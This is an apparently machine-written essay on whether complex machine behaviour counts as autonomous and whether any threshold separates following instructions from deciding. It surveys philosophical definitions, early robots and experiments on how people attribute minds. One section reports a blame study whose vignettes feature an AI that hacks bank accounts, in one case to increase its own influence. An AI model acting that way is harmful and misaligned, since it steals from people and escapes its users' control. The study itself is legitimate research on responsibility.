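# Autonomy in artificial systems: when complex behaviour looks self-directed, and whether there is a threshold

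## What complexity, autonomy and agency mean, and what a threshold would have to do

In the study of artificial systems, autonomy is the capacity of a machine or program to direct its own activity, in some sense of "direct". Engineers apply the word to vacuum cleaners, cars and weapons, philosophers to persons, and biologists to organisms. When a complicated machine does something unexpected, people say that it "decided for itself". They say this more about language-model agents than about most machines, because these agents are large language models running in a loop with tools and can take many steps toward a task before anyone looks at the result. It is hard to say whether there is a point at which such a system stops executing instructions and starts making its own decisions, partly because the key words each have several meanings.

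"Autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and according to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) it first described city-states that governed themselves. People later applied it to individuals, and engineers applied it to machines less rigid than a conveyor belt. Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complained that roboticists and AI researchers used the word without a single concept in mind, whereas biology, philosophy, ethics and law shared the concept of making one's own laws. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2008) called autonomy a "buzz-word" in *Autonomy: What is it?*, her introduction to a journal issue meant to clarify the term, and warned that the clarifications might not be consistent with one another.

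### Three senses of autonomy

A robot vacuum cleaner that runs for an hour while its owner is at work has operational autonomy, meaning that it works for a period without a person directing or approving each step. It would have less if its software asked permission before entering each room. Roboticists mostly use "autonomy" in this sense, and numbered levels of autonomy usually grade it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats it as something a developer chooses. Even this sense is used loosely. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) reviewed how the word had been used in artificial life, the field that builds systems with some of the features of living things. They found that one author applied it even to remotely controlled robots such as a Mars explorer, while another used it for robots that carry their own power and computing on board.

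A traffic light on a fixed timer stores a record of which phase it is in, and that record determines the next colour whatever the cars do. A lamp wired to a daylight sensor has no such memory, and its state depends only on the daylight. The traffic light has more self-determination, meaning that its next state depends more on its own internal state and less on its surroundings. *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (2008) proposes a measure along these lines: how much the system's present state still helps to predict its next one when the history of the environment is already known.

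An adult who leaves a well-paid job because she has come to think the work dishonest is autonomous in a way that neither machine is, because she governs herself by her own standards and can revise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes such a person as directed by considerations and desires that do not simply come from outside. Kant understood autonomy as self-legislation. In line with this, *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reserves "strong" autonomy for the ability to set one's own goals and values, and uses "weak" autonomy for the ability to choose the means to goals that someone else supplies. Philosophers have long disagreed about what self-government requires in detail, and the encyclopedia's companion entry, *Personal Autonomy* (2002), reports a wide range of competing answers.

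Something can have one of these properties without the other. A trainee surgeon whose supervisor approves every incision has almost no operational autonomy while she operates, but she is still a self-governing adult. The vacuum cleaner has operational autonomy but does not govern itself. So a machine's ability to run unattended for a week is not, by itself, evidence that it has standards of its own. People who talk loosely about machines deciding for themselves often infer the second from the first without noticing. Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a chapter written for a handbook on the ethics of AI, separates the two. It describes a self-driving car as governing itself in the mild sense that people cede control to it within its domain, but holds that a fully autonomous agent would have to arrive at its own plan of life and change it in the light of experience.

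Boden (1993) had earlier tried to bring most of these ideas together in *Autonomy and Artificiality*. She began with two conflicting intuitions. One is that a creature has little autonomy if its surroundings dictate its responses. The other, common among builders of insect-like robots, is that a creature following an internal plan somebody else wrote is a puppet, and that a robot whose body suits it to cope with its environment is better off. To reconcile them, she argued that autonomy is a matter of degree. It increases with how far a creature's own history shapes its responses, how far its controlling mechanisms arose within it rather than being imposed by a designer, and how far it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them.

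That is probably the most useful short survey of the concept, but it describes systems along three dimensions without setting a threshold or ranking them overall. Suppose one robot learns a great deal from experience but cannot inspect its own workings, while another can inspect and rewrite its plans but started from plans that its maker wrote. Boden does not say how to weigh the dimensions against each other, so we cannot tell which robot is more autonomous. Wheeler separately objects that a creature could score well on all three dimensions and the account would still not explain what makes a life-plan the creature's own.

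### Why complexity is a different matter

Complexity here means how long a description of a system or its behaviour has to be. Payroll programs and storms are both complex, but people don't call them autonomous. A large employer's payroll program has to encode tax bands, pension rules, sick leave, and exceptions to all of them. A full description of a storm would have to give the pressure, temperature and moisture at an enormous number of points.

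How hard a system is to predict is also a separate question from how long it takes to describe. The payroll program takes a long time to describe but should be predictable. Boden discusses the opposite case, a simulation of flocking in which each artificial bird follows three short rules: keep a minimum distance from other objects, match the velocity of its neighbours, and move toward their centre. The flock parts around an obstacle and closes up again on the far side, though none of the rules refers to the flock as a whole. Boden also points to chaotic processes, where the equations may be brief and fully deterministic, but the only way to learn the outcome is to run them.

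This matters because, as Boden remarks, people commonly associate autonomy with unpredictability. Daria Kim argues against that association in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (Max Planck Law, 2024). Neural networks surprise their developers, Kim argues, because they perform a vast number of nonlinear numerical operations on data nobody has fully examined, and reading agency into the surprise is as odd as personifying the growth of a crystal. This argument undermines the inference from "I could not predict it" to "it chose", but it does less to show that the system didn't choose. Kim also stresses that each output is the end of a chain of cause and effect which the model has no power to break, but anyone who thinks that brains are physical systems will say much the same of people.

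Some simple things meet published definitions of an autonomous agent, which suggests that complexity is not what makes something autonomous. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected ten definitions then in use and found no general agreement among them. The best-known textbook of the day counted as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that every program meets this definition if taking input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting. Their own, narrower definition requires an autonomous agent to be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over time, pursue "its own agenda", and affect what it will sense later through its actions.

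The payroll program fails the definition on two counts. Its output does not normally alter its later input, and it does not operate continuously, since it runs once and then stops until something calls it again. A thermostat meets both conditions because it runs continuously, sensing the temperature and switching the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser anticipated this result and accepted it, remarking that strange things happen at the extremes of a definition. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, notes that Jennings and Wooldridge, whose definition was also influential, classed a simple thermostat as an autonomous agent too.

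What does the sorting, then, is a feedback loop that keeps running. Franklin and Graesser's spell checkers make this plain. One that a writer calls up at the end of a document is typically no agent, and one that watches the typing and corrects on the fly might well be, though both could use the same dictionary. One could probably get the payroll program over the line with a few more instructions, so that it wakes itself each month, reads the balances it left behind and corrects its own overpayments. It would be hardly any more complex than before. (The phrase "its own agenda" is no obstacle, because Franklin and Graesser let it include goals that a designer built in.)

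### Agency, goals and the intentional stance

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises usage across biology, philosophy and AI by defining agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Philosophers often require more. The standard definition, cited in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), is the capacity to act intentionally, which many philosophers tie to having mental states. Under the first definition, one can ask whether a thermostat is an agent without first asking whether it has a mind.

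*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses examples to distinguish agency from operational autonomy, two ideas that many writers conflate. A program that runs calculations in the background without supervision has a lot of autonomy, even if it can do little else. The ability to modify an environment through tools is relevant to agency, but a program with that ability may still ask its user for approval at every step.

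Goal-directedness is how well one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it serves some stated goal. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) gives a similar definition, the degree to which a system acts as if someone had designed or trained it for a particular measurable objective. Abel and colleagues observe that one can credit even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. Anyone using these definitions therefore also has to decide which goals are worth taking seriously.

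Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. A belief that the kettle is on is about the kettle, while the kettle itself is not about anything. The word does not mean intending to do something, although intentions, like beliefs, are about something.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on its material state and the laws of nature. The design stance relies on the assumption that its parts will do the jobs their designer gave them. The intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what it would be sensible for it to do. A person might use the intentional stance to play against a chess computer whose program is too complicated to follow. Whether success with this method makes the computer an agent in any further sense is a separate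 philosophical dispute.

### Two questions

Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody who is trying to explain and predict it. So when people say that a machine decides for itself, they might be describing the machine or something about themselves.

The first question is which features of a machine, and which facts about the person watching, lead that person to attribute agency, intention or autonomy to it. Experiments on people can answer that. The second is whether there is a threshold that does not depend on the observers. Experiments on people cannot settle this, because people can make a judgement quite reliably whether or not it follows a real property. They see faces in clouds, where there are none, but they can also judge by touch, with some errors, which of two pans is really hotter. Judgements of autonomy could resemble either.

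Abel and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the line exists. They argue that before deciding whether something is an agent, we have to choose where it ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to use in deciding what causes its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adapting. They call such a set of choices a reference frame, and they hold that whether the thermostat is an agent depends on the frame.

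### Four requirements for a threshold

Anyone who proposes a threshold between executing instructions and making one's own decisions is claiming more than that the word "autonomous" is handy. To be a principled one, the threshold would have to meet four requirements:

1. Informed observers who apply it to the same system reach the same verdict.
2. Somebody can check whether a system meets it.
3. It marks a difference in kind, or else a cut on a scale that somebody can justify.
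4. It sorts the clear cases correctly, with a thermostat below the line and an adult human above it.

Agreement is hard to reach. The AI researcher Daniel Polani told Becker (2022), in *Mind and Machine*, that autonomy is like life, in that "we know it when we see it" but struggle to define it. He gave the example of an ant colony. Is the ant autonomous, or the colony, and what if two colonies merge? Two entomologists could know all the same facts about ants and still answer differently. The requirement is, however, compatible with Abel and colleagues' view. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and physicists agree about speeds once they have named the frame. A threshold could meet the requirement in the same way if its frame were stated and there were some reason to prefer that frame to the others.

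Sanchis distinguishes attributes, such as whether a program can copy itself to another computer, from qualities, whose content depends on one's point of view. One can always establish whether a program has an attribute. He classes autonomy as a quality, along with intelligence, so a usable threshold would have to replace it, or some part of it, with something more like an attribute. Watching a system from outside may also not be enough to tell whether it is autonomous. Becker gives the example of a can-can dancer and a patient under a doctor's reflex hammer, who both kick.

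The wording about kinds and cuts leaves room for Boden's view that autonomy comes in degrees. People mature gradually, but countries still set a voting age because they need a cutoff, and they can give reasons for putting it in the late teens. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe a similar choice between "scientific" definitions, which aim to capture divisions that exist in nature, and "engineering" definitions, which aim to be useful for some purpose. Either kind of definition could supply a threshold. But a threshold chosen for a practical purpose can serve that purpose without being a discovery about what machines are.

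The threshold at issue is the one people have in mind when they wonder whether a machine has begun to make its own decisions. Some people call thermostats agents, so treating them as clearly below the threshold may look like begging the question, but a threshold that thermostats pass would not help identify when a machine has begun to decide for itself. Including humans as a clear case guards against the opposite error, a definition too strict for humans to meet. Sanchis notes that if autonomy meant acting without intervention from others and controlling one's own actions and internal state, humans would not fully qualify, because they control neither all of their actions nor their internal state. The list deliberately leaves out dogs, infants, ant colonies and language-model agents, because Lundgren and Wood ask that a definition not prejudge the debates that will rest on it, and those debates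 are about such cases.

Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent meets the requirements for a threshold only in part. An observer can check most of it by looking for the feedback loop and seeing whether the process persists. Observers may disagree about what counts as the environment, though, and Franklin and Graesser grant that the answer matters. By their account, a robot whose only sensors are visual stops being an agent when the lights go out. The presence or absence of a loop could plausibly be a difference in kind, but the definition then counts a thermostat as an agent, so it fails as a threshold for making one's own decisions. Franklin and Graesser offered it as the broadest class of agents, for others to narrow. Froese and colleagues found problems with both broad and strict definitions across their whole field. The broad ones were so easy to meet that they threatened to make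 the word meaningless, and the strict ones, which require a system to produce and maintain itself as an organism does, left out nearly every machine anyone had built.

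## What makes observers see self-direction: simple machines and experiments with people

Even a very simple machine can lead people to say that it is acting for itself, without an agreed definition of what that means. In 1948 and 1949, the neurobiologist William Grey Walter built two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, from war-surplus parts and old alarm clocks. People called them tortoises because they crawled around under plastic shells. Each had one photocell, one switch that closed when the shell bumped into something, separate motors for driving and steering, and a circuit that Walter compared to two nerve cells.

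The photocell turned with the steering, so in a dark room it scanned the tortoise's surroundings as the tortoise crawled. A moderate light stopped the steering motor, and the tortoise headed roughly for the lamp. When it got close, the light became strong enough to restart the steering motor, and the tortoise veered away. To someone watching from across the room, this looks like an animal that is curious about lamps and wary of them.

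Walter's best-known demonstration used a mirror. Each tortoise carried a pilot lamp that went out whenever the steering motor stopped. When a tortoise faced the mirror, its photocell detected the lamp's reflection, which stopped the steering and put the lamp out. Without the reflection, the steering restarted and the lamp came back on, so the lamp flickered and the tortoise jigged in front of the glass. Walter remarked that if an animal did this, an observer might accept it as evidence of some self-awareness. But the wiring fully explains the behaviour and includes no mechanism for recognising a tortoise.

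Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made a related point in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) about an ant walking home across a beach. The ant turns aside at a steep ripple, goes round a pebble, and doubles back from a hollow, leaving an irregular path that would take a long time to describe. Simon argued that most of this complexity comes from the beach, and that the ant may simply be heading for its nest and going round whatever is in the way. Someone who saw the track without the beach could easily conclude that the ant had planned its route.

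Simon suggested that human behaviour, too, is complex largely because people's surroundings are. So if a long and intricate record of behaviour is poor evidence of a complicated mind in an ant or a machine, it is also poor evidence in a person.

### Fear and aggression from two wires

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg took the idea further in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about fourteen types of imaginary machine. The second type is a small cart with a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each of its two back wheels. A wire connects each sensor to one of the motors, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster that motor turns. The cart has no memory, map or program.

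If a lamp is ahead of the cart and slightly to its left, the left sensor gets more light than the right. In this example, the left sensor reads 6, the right reads 4, and each motor runs at the speed of the reading it receives.

If the wires run straight back, the left wheel turns at 6 and the right wheel at 4. The faster left wheel turns the cart to the right, away from the lamp. Soon the lamp is behind it, both readings fall, and the cart slows until it is barely moving in a dim part of the room.

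If the wires cross, the left wheel turns at 4 and the right wheel at 6, so the cart swings left, towards the lamp. As the cart turns to face the lamp, the two sensor readings become equal and it straightens out. Both readings rise as it gets nearer, to 10 and then 20, and it hits the lamp at its top speed.

Braitenberg called the cart with straight wires a coward and the cart with crossed wires aggressive, and he wrote that both dislike lights. He then reversed the effect of the sensors, so that light slows the motors. He used the word "love" for the behaviour of the cart with straight wires, which now turns towards the lamp and stops facing it.

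The emotional words can be used to predict the cart's behaviour up to a point, but they fail when the lamp is exactly in front of the coward. Both sensors then read the same, so both wheels turn at the same speed and the cart drives straight into the lamp it supposedly fears, unless something knocks it off course. Braitenberg chose the labels himself for a thought experiment, and he collected no data on what viewers would say.

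Braitenberg called the general lesson of these carts the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. Building a cart is downhill, because the builder knows the wires and only has to follow what they do. Working back from the behaviour to the wires is uphill, because many different circuits would produce the same movements, and an observer who can't open the cart can't tell which one it has. Braitenberg thought that such observers tend to guess at a more complicated mechanism than the real one.

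The cart shows how that happens. Saying that it is afraid of lamps suggests that it can tell a lamp from a window, expects to be harmed, and will be warier next time. The cart's two wires do none of this. But Braitenberg did not test his psychological claim, and people can also underestimate how complex a system is, as when a chatbot's one-word reply, "yes", gives them no hint of the billions of multiplications that produced it.

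### Movement and apparent goals

Psychologists had already found a similar effect using only moving shapes. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animated film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around near a rectangle, part of which opens and shuts like a door. They asked 34 undergraduates to write down what happened. Only one described the film purely in terms of geometry, and nearly all the others told a story about people.

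Two things in the film might prompt such stories. The shapes start, stop and turn with nothing pushing them, and they seem to have goals, since one chases and another gets away. Braitenberg's simplest vehicle moves by itself but has no obvious goal. It has one sensor and one motor, goes faster where it is warm and slower where it is cold, and friction knocks it off course. He expected people to call it alive, because dead matter doesn't move like that.

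Apparent goals seem to strengthen the impression of self-direction beyond what self-started motion does. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, reviewed brain-imaging studies of people watching animated shapes. Some brain areas used for thinking about other minds were more active when the shapes moved in a social or purposeful way than when they moved randomly or mechanically. Shapes that wander at random also move by themselves, so self-started motion can't explain the difference. In another of these studies, just imagining that a set of moving shapes was alive raised activity in such areas, so the impression comes partly from the viewer.

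An apparent goal also makes behaviour easier to predict, at least in outline. Someone who believes that the cart with crossed wires hates lamps can predict where it will end up, though not its exact path. Heider made a similar point about his film, in a passage that Waytz and colleagues quote. Viewed as bare movement, the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items", but it acquires a unified structure once the viewer gives the shapes motives.

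### Failure to predict

People may see minds in things because they want to predict them. Waytz and colleagues proposed that this is one cause among several, and that a machine should therefore seem more likely to have a mind when it is hard to predict. They tested the idea in six studies, most of them quite small.

Waytz and colleagues first asked 49 undergraduates to mark on a line how often their computer gave them trouble and how far it appeared to have a mind of its own. The two answers correlated at 0.52. In a second group of 63, who were asked about "beliefs and desires" instead of a mind of its own, the correlation was 0.34. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that other factors could produce these correlations, such as how well people understand their computers.

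For the next study, they described 30 robotic gadgets to 32 people. One was Clocky, a furry alarm clock. Half the participants read that the owner could program Clocky to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. The other half read that it "either runs away from you, or it jumps on top of you". Participants then rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, and were told to take the words literally. Gadgets described as unpredictable averaged 2.02 on a seven-point scale, and those described as predictable averaged 1.69.

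The difference is reliable but small, and both averages are close to "not at all". Unpredictability also may not have caused it. The owner of the predictable Clocky could also control it, and the researchers checked their manipulation by asking about control, where the ratings were 5.11 for the predictable gadgets and 2.85 for the unpredictable ones. So the result fits the idea that people see minds in things they can't control about as well as it fits the idea that they see minds in things they can't predict. In an earlier experiment that Waytz and colleagues cite, people who were denied control over a set of moving marbles described them in more intentional terms than people who had control, which suggests that control matters.

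People who say that an alarm clock has a mind of its own may only be using a figure of speech. To test this, Waytz and colleagues scanned the brains of 23 people while they rated the gadgets. The unpredictable gadgets again got higher ratings, 2.73 against 1.58 on a five-point scale. One brain region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, was more active for the unpredictable gadgets. This region is active when people think about other minds, but also when they process rewards and prediction errors, as the researchers acknowledge. They looked at which other areas were active along with it and found a network that people use to think about others. This makes it more plausible that people were attributing minds to the gadgets, but doesn't settle the question.

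*Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, a 2020 review, describes another brain-scanning experiment, in which people interacted with a robot, a computer program and a human being. Only the human partner engaged the brain areas involved in thinking about minds. Both results could be right, since one compares gadgets with other gadgets and the other compares machines with people. An unpredictable alarm clock may seem slightly more like a person than a predictable one does, but still not much like one.

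In one of the six studies, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum used a computer to ask a robot named Asimo ten yes-or-no questions of their own. The computer picked the answers at random, regardless of the question, giving some visitors five of each answer and others eight of one and two of the other. Visitors then rated Asimo for having a mind, which included such things as free will, desires and beliefs. Its average score out of 5 was 1.87 when the answers were evenly split, 1.57 when they were mostly yes, and 1.26 when they were mostly no, though the difference between the even split and mostly yes was not statistically significant by itself. On average, then, visitors gave the highest ratings when the random answers were equally likely to be yes or no.

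When Waytz and colleagues asked 39 people which kind of movement was more typical of a human, 24 chose predictable movement. This counts against the explanation that an unpredictable machine simply reminds people of humans. In another version of the experiment, 63 people watched six clips of a household robot, each of which stopped before the robot had finished what it was doing. Half of them had to predict what would happen next and earned a dollar for each correct answer. They rated the robot's mind at 2.20 out of 7, against 1.65 for the rest. Both groups saw the same behaviour, so the difference must have come from the observers and their task.

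In the last study, 42 people watched videos of a dog, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes. They described two of these as if they were human and the other two as a strict behaviourist would. They felt that they could understand and predict the humanised ones better, but the researchers measured only that feeling. It might often be justified for something with a stable goal, like the cart that runs into lamps, but it couldn't be for Asimo in the museum, because no theory about its desires would have helped anybody guess the next answer.

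An apparent goal and a failure to predict are therefore different grounds for talking about a mind. People who infer a goal have at least noticed a pattern in the behaviour, but a mind inferred from surprise may reflect only the observer's ignorance. Ratings like these can't support some theorists' view that autonomy consists of unpredictability, because that view is about machines and the ratings record people's impressions of them.

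### Mixed readings of a humanoid robot

A robot with a face and hands gives people many cues at once. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) tested whether people would explain the behaviour of iCub, a robot the size of a small child, by beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. They made 34 short photo stories in which iCub grasps, points at or looks at something. Each story came with a mechanical explanation, such as calibration, and a mental one, such as curiosity, and 106 Italian speakers moved a slider towards whichever they found more plausible.

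On a scale from 0 for fully mechanical to 100 for fully mental, the average rating was 40.73. Marchesi and colleagues emphasise that this is well above zero, but that is a weak test, because any answer short of the mechanical end pulls the average above zero. The variation in the answers is more informative. The most mechanical story averaged about 10 and the most mental one about 78, though the robot was the same and the researchers had kept its facial expression constant.

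Nine of the 34 stories averaged above the midpoint, and eight of these showed iCub with one other person. This suggests that another person's presence makes a robot look more purposeful, but the stories also differed in other ways, and five stories with people in them averaged on the mechanical side. When Marchesi and colleagues analysed which answers tended to go together, the number of people in the picture did not emerge as an underlying factor.

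People varied too. Among the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones. Age, gender and education did not explain who did which. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, later developed the questionnaire into a test of how strongly a given person tends towards mental explanations. If the same photographs of the same robot can lead two people to opposite readings, ordinary judgement is not going to supply the agreed verdicts that a threshold needs. (It doesn't follow that experts with a clear criterion would disagree as well.)

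The sliders also don't show how seriously people meant their answers. Participants had to choose a point between two sentences that the researchers had written, and couldn't reject both. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human actor for comparison, but people found it very odd to explain a person's behaviour by the calibration of motors. The researchers also describe an earlier experiment in which people explained a robot's behaviour and a person's in very similar mental terms, but were less confident about the robot. They point out that taking the intentional stance towards a robot doesn't require the robot to have real beliefs or desires, and may just be a convenient way to talk.

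In nearly all of these experiments, we can't mark people's answers right or wrong, because doing so would require an independent way to tell whether iCub is curious or whether Clocky has a mind of its own, which is what is in dispute.

When people are asked only who is operating a robot, their answers can be checked. In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022) had people work in pairs on a button-pressing task with an iCub robot beside them. A participant pressed a button for one colour and the robot did so for the other. The robot's presses were controlled sometimes by a program and sometimes by the other member of the pair, from another room. The program's reaction times fell within the human range, but its pattern of fast and slow responses differed from the human one.

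Participants identified the human operator more often than chance would predict. Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game* reports that when the program was in control, they guessed wrong more than half the time. Ciardo and colleagues concluded that people are sensitive to humanness and that a human-like range of timing may be one of the cues they use. On their own, these two results would also fit a simpler explanation, that participants tended to answer "human" whatever they saw.

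Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that people can detect autonomy. The robot running its own program had more operational autonomy than the one controlled by a person in another room. A participant who correctly sensed a human mind was detecting the operator's mind, which is no evidence of autonomy in the robot.

### Chatbots and agents

Chatbots talk fluently and in the first person, though they have no body whose movements could suggest life. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study in which people talked to a chatbot for a month, one participant said "It has a mind of its own". Waytz and colleagues had used the same phrase when asking people about their computers. Users in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), by contrast, denied that chatbots had real human qualities, even though they formed deep attachments to them.

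When asked to compare them in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people placed many kinds of AI between inanimate objects and ants in agency, by which the researchers meant the capacity to plan and act. The public has therefore not generally concluded that these systems are agents like us, even though people can be quick to use the language of minds about a machine in front of them.

Observers also disagree about the same chatbot. Anicker and Flaßhoff (2024) ran an experiment with ChatGPT and then gave participants a questionnaire. Timaite and Castelle (2025) report in *Agents without Agency* that the chatbot took on an agentic quality for some participants and not for others. Timaite and Castelle, who draw on sociology and anthropology, treat this as support for a much broader claim. They hold that agency consists in other people treating something as an agent, which varies with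 the observer and the setting, and that it is not a property of an individual system. On that view, it makes no sense to ask whether the participants who saw an agent were right.

Observers can disagree even when there is a right answer, though, as when two doctors differ over whether an X-ray shows a broken bone. Anicker and Flaßhoff's findings are what one would expect if agency is only ever an attribution, but also if it is a real property that people are bad at detecting. Timaite and Castelle also argue that agency is inseparable from being answerable to others for what one does. That may be true of the kind of agency that matters in court. It is harder to see why it should be true of agency in the thinner sense many engineers use, such as a thermostat's capacity to steer a room towards a temperature.

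Timaite and Castelle also suspect that companies benefit from describing their products as agents, because the description moves blame from the developer to the machine. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) gives some evidence on where people put the blame. In its five online studies, British and American participants read a story in which an AI system obtains money by hacking bank accounts. They then rated from 0 to 100 how far the human user and the AI each caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome.

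In the second study, with about 160 people, three versions of the story gave the AI different amounts of freedom. In one, the user told it to make money by hacking. In another, the user told it only to make money, and it chose hacking by itself. In the last, it also came up with the goal, because it had worked out that money would increase its influence. These were the average ratings for causing the losses:

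| What the AI chose | AI | Human user |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the means | 62 | 82 |
| The means | 80 | 51 |
| Both the goal and the means | 78 | 48 |

The AI's rating rises when it chooses the means, but Carro and Lagnado found no significant further change when it also chooses the goal. If ordinary judgement draws a line at the choice of means, that is surprising, because philosophers who distinguish strong autonomy from weak usually treat the choice of goals as the important step.

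That interpretation calls for caution. The ratings in the middle version were already close to 80, which left limited room for them to rise. The versions also differ in more than the AI's freedom. The user orders a crime in the first but makes an innocent request in the second, so some of the fall in the user's rating probably reflects innocence. Most importantly, the stories stated explicitly what the AI had decided for itself, so the ratings can show what people conclude once they accept that a machine made a choice, but not what would lead them to accept it. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* argues more broadly that research on how people interpret other minds relies too much on screens and written vignettes, which are far from daily life.

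Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the banks. Participants rated the person above 90 as a cause and the AI below 30. In the original version, the human who made the same innocent request scored 51. An AI that ordered the hacking was also rated lower (56) than a person who did so (82). Participants thus gave a machine less causal weight than a human for playing the same part. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the machine as less autonomous even when it makes the same decision in the story. Alternatively, people may be reluctant to hold a machine to account, however freely it acts, because there is nobody to punish.

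The fourth study added the company that had developed the AI. Participants rated the developer as a major cause of the theft, about level with the AI when the AI had picked the means, even though the developer was much further removed from the theft. This is not what one would expect if talk of agents led people to excuse developers. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings and left the AI's largely unchanged.

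Wording can also change these judgements. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, found that making an AI the grammatical agent of a sentence changes how much responsibility people assign to the system and to those who made it. Carro and Lagnado's fifth study instead described the AI as two parts, a language model that worked out the steps and a separate tool that carried them out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool at 78 and the language model at 69. The user's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although the request and the accounts that lost money were the same.

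## Does being usefully described as an agent make a system one?

The museum visitors who credited Asimo with a mind were no better at guessing its random answers, but a chess player who supposes that a computer wants to keep its queen gets a fair idea of what the computer will do. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, based a theory of belief on that difference. He argued that if treating a system as a rational agent reliably predicts its behaviour in many different situations, then the system really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them.

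Dennett had been more cautious ten years earlier, in 1971. He called doubts about whether a chess computer really has beliefs "misplaced", because he was claiming only that people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it. On his later view, once someone agrees that a machine is predictable in this way, there is no further question about whether it really has aims.

### One chess move, predicted twice

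Suppose a chess program's queen is under attack and has only one safe square. Anyone who knows the game will predict that the queen goes there, by assuming that the program wants to win, that losing the queen would make winning harder, and that the program can see the safe square. Dennett reckons that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so this method, the intentional stance, usually narrows the options without picking one.

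An engineer could in principle predict the same move from the circuits. She would record the state of every transistor when the opponent's move arrives, then work out how each affects the next until the program's reply appears. Her method would also predict events the chess player can't foresee, such as a memory chip failing, but it would take billions of steps instead of the chess player's three or so.

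This makes the aims look useful only to people who can't do the engineer's calculation. Dennett replied with a story, developed from an objection by Robert Nozick, about Martians who can do it. They predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone dial and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. Dennett thought they would still miss that the market would have reacted in the same way if the broker had moved his fingers differently or someone else had placed the order. Similarly, a different program on different chips would also have saved its queen, and a list of voltages would not show this regularity shared by the two machines.

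### What makes a pattern real

Dennett needed a way to tell real patterns from imaginary ones, since astrologers also claim to see regularities that other people miss. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) took one from information theory. A grid of 900 dots, each black or white, can always be sent dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with nine stray dots among them, it takes fewer bits to send the rule for drawing the bars and then the positions of the nine exceptions. Ten bits can identify any of the 900 positions, so the exceptions take only 90 bits, and the rule is short.

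Dennett counts a pattern in a grid of dots as real if some description of the grid is shorter than a dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever finds that description. The more stray dots there are, the less space such a description saves, and in a random grid it saves none.

To show how beliefs and desires could meet this criterion, Dennett used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and otherwise turns off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. He cites an estimate that a self-copying machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells. Someone who knew the cells were playing chess could predict White's next move by working out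 the best one, while someone who didn't know could predict the cells only by applying the rule to trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

The example is persuasive because everybody knows the grid's rule and can see every cell, so talk of the program wanting checkmate can't be a placeholder for some ingredient that science has yet to find. This short description risks error, since the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and wreck it. Dennett accepts that risk in exchange for brevity, and points out that scientists do the same whenever they use an idealised model.

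Dennett's criterion leaves some questions about what a system believes and wants to the observer. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well, but they disagree about some important cases, and each man attributes his own theory's failures to noise. If neither theory has the better record in the long run, Dennett thinks no deeper fact settles which one gives Ella's real beliefs. Two informed observers of an artificial agent could therefore disagree about whether an act served one of its aims or was an error, without either being wrong. They would presumably still agree that it was an agent.

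Dennett didn't intend any of this to supply a threshold. He does exclude some things, such as the lectern he was speaking from, because saying that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world predicts only that it will stay put, which everyone already knew. But he counts both a thermostat and a clam as very simple intentional systems.

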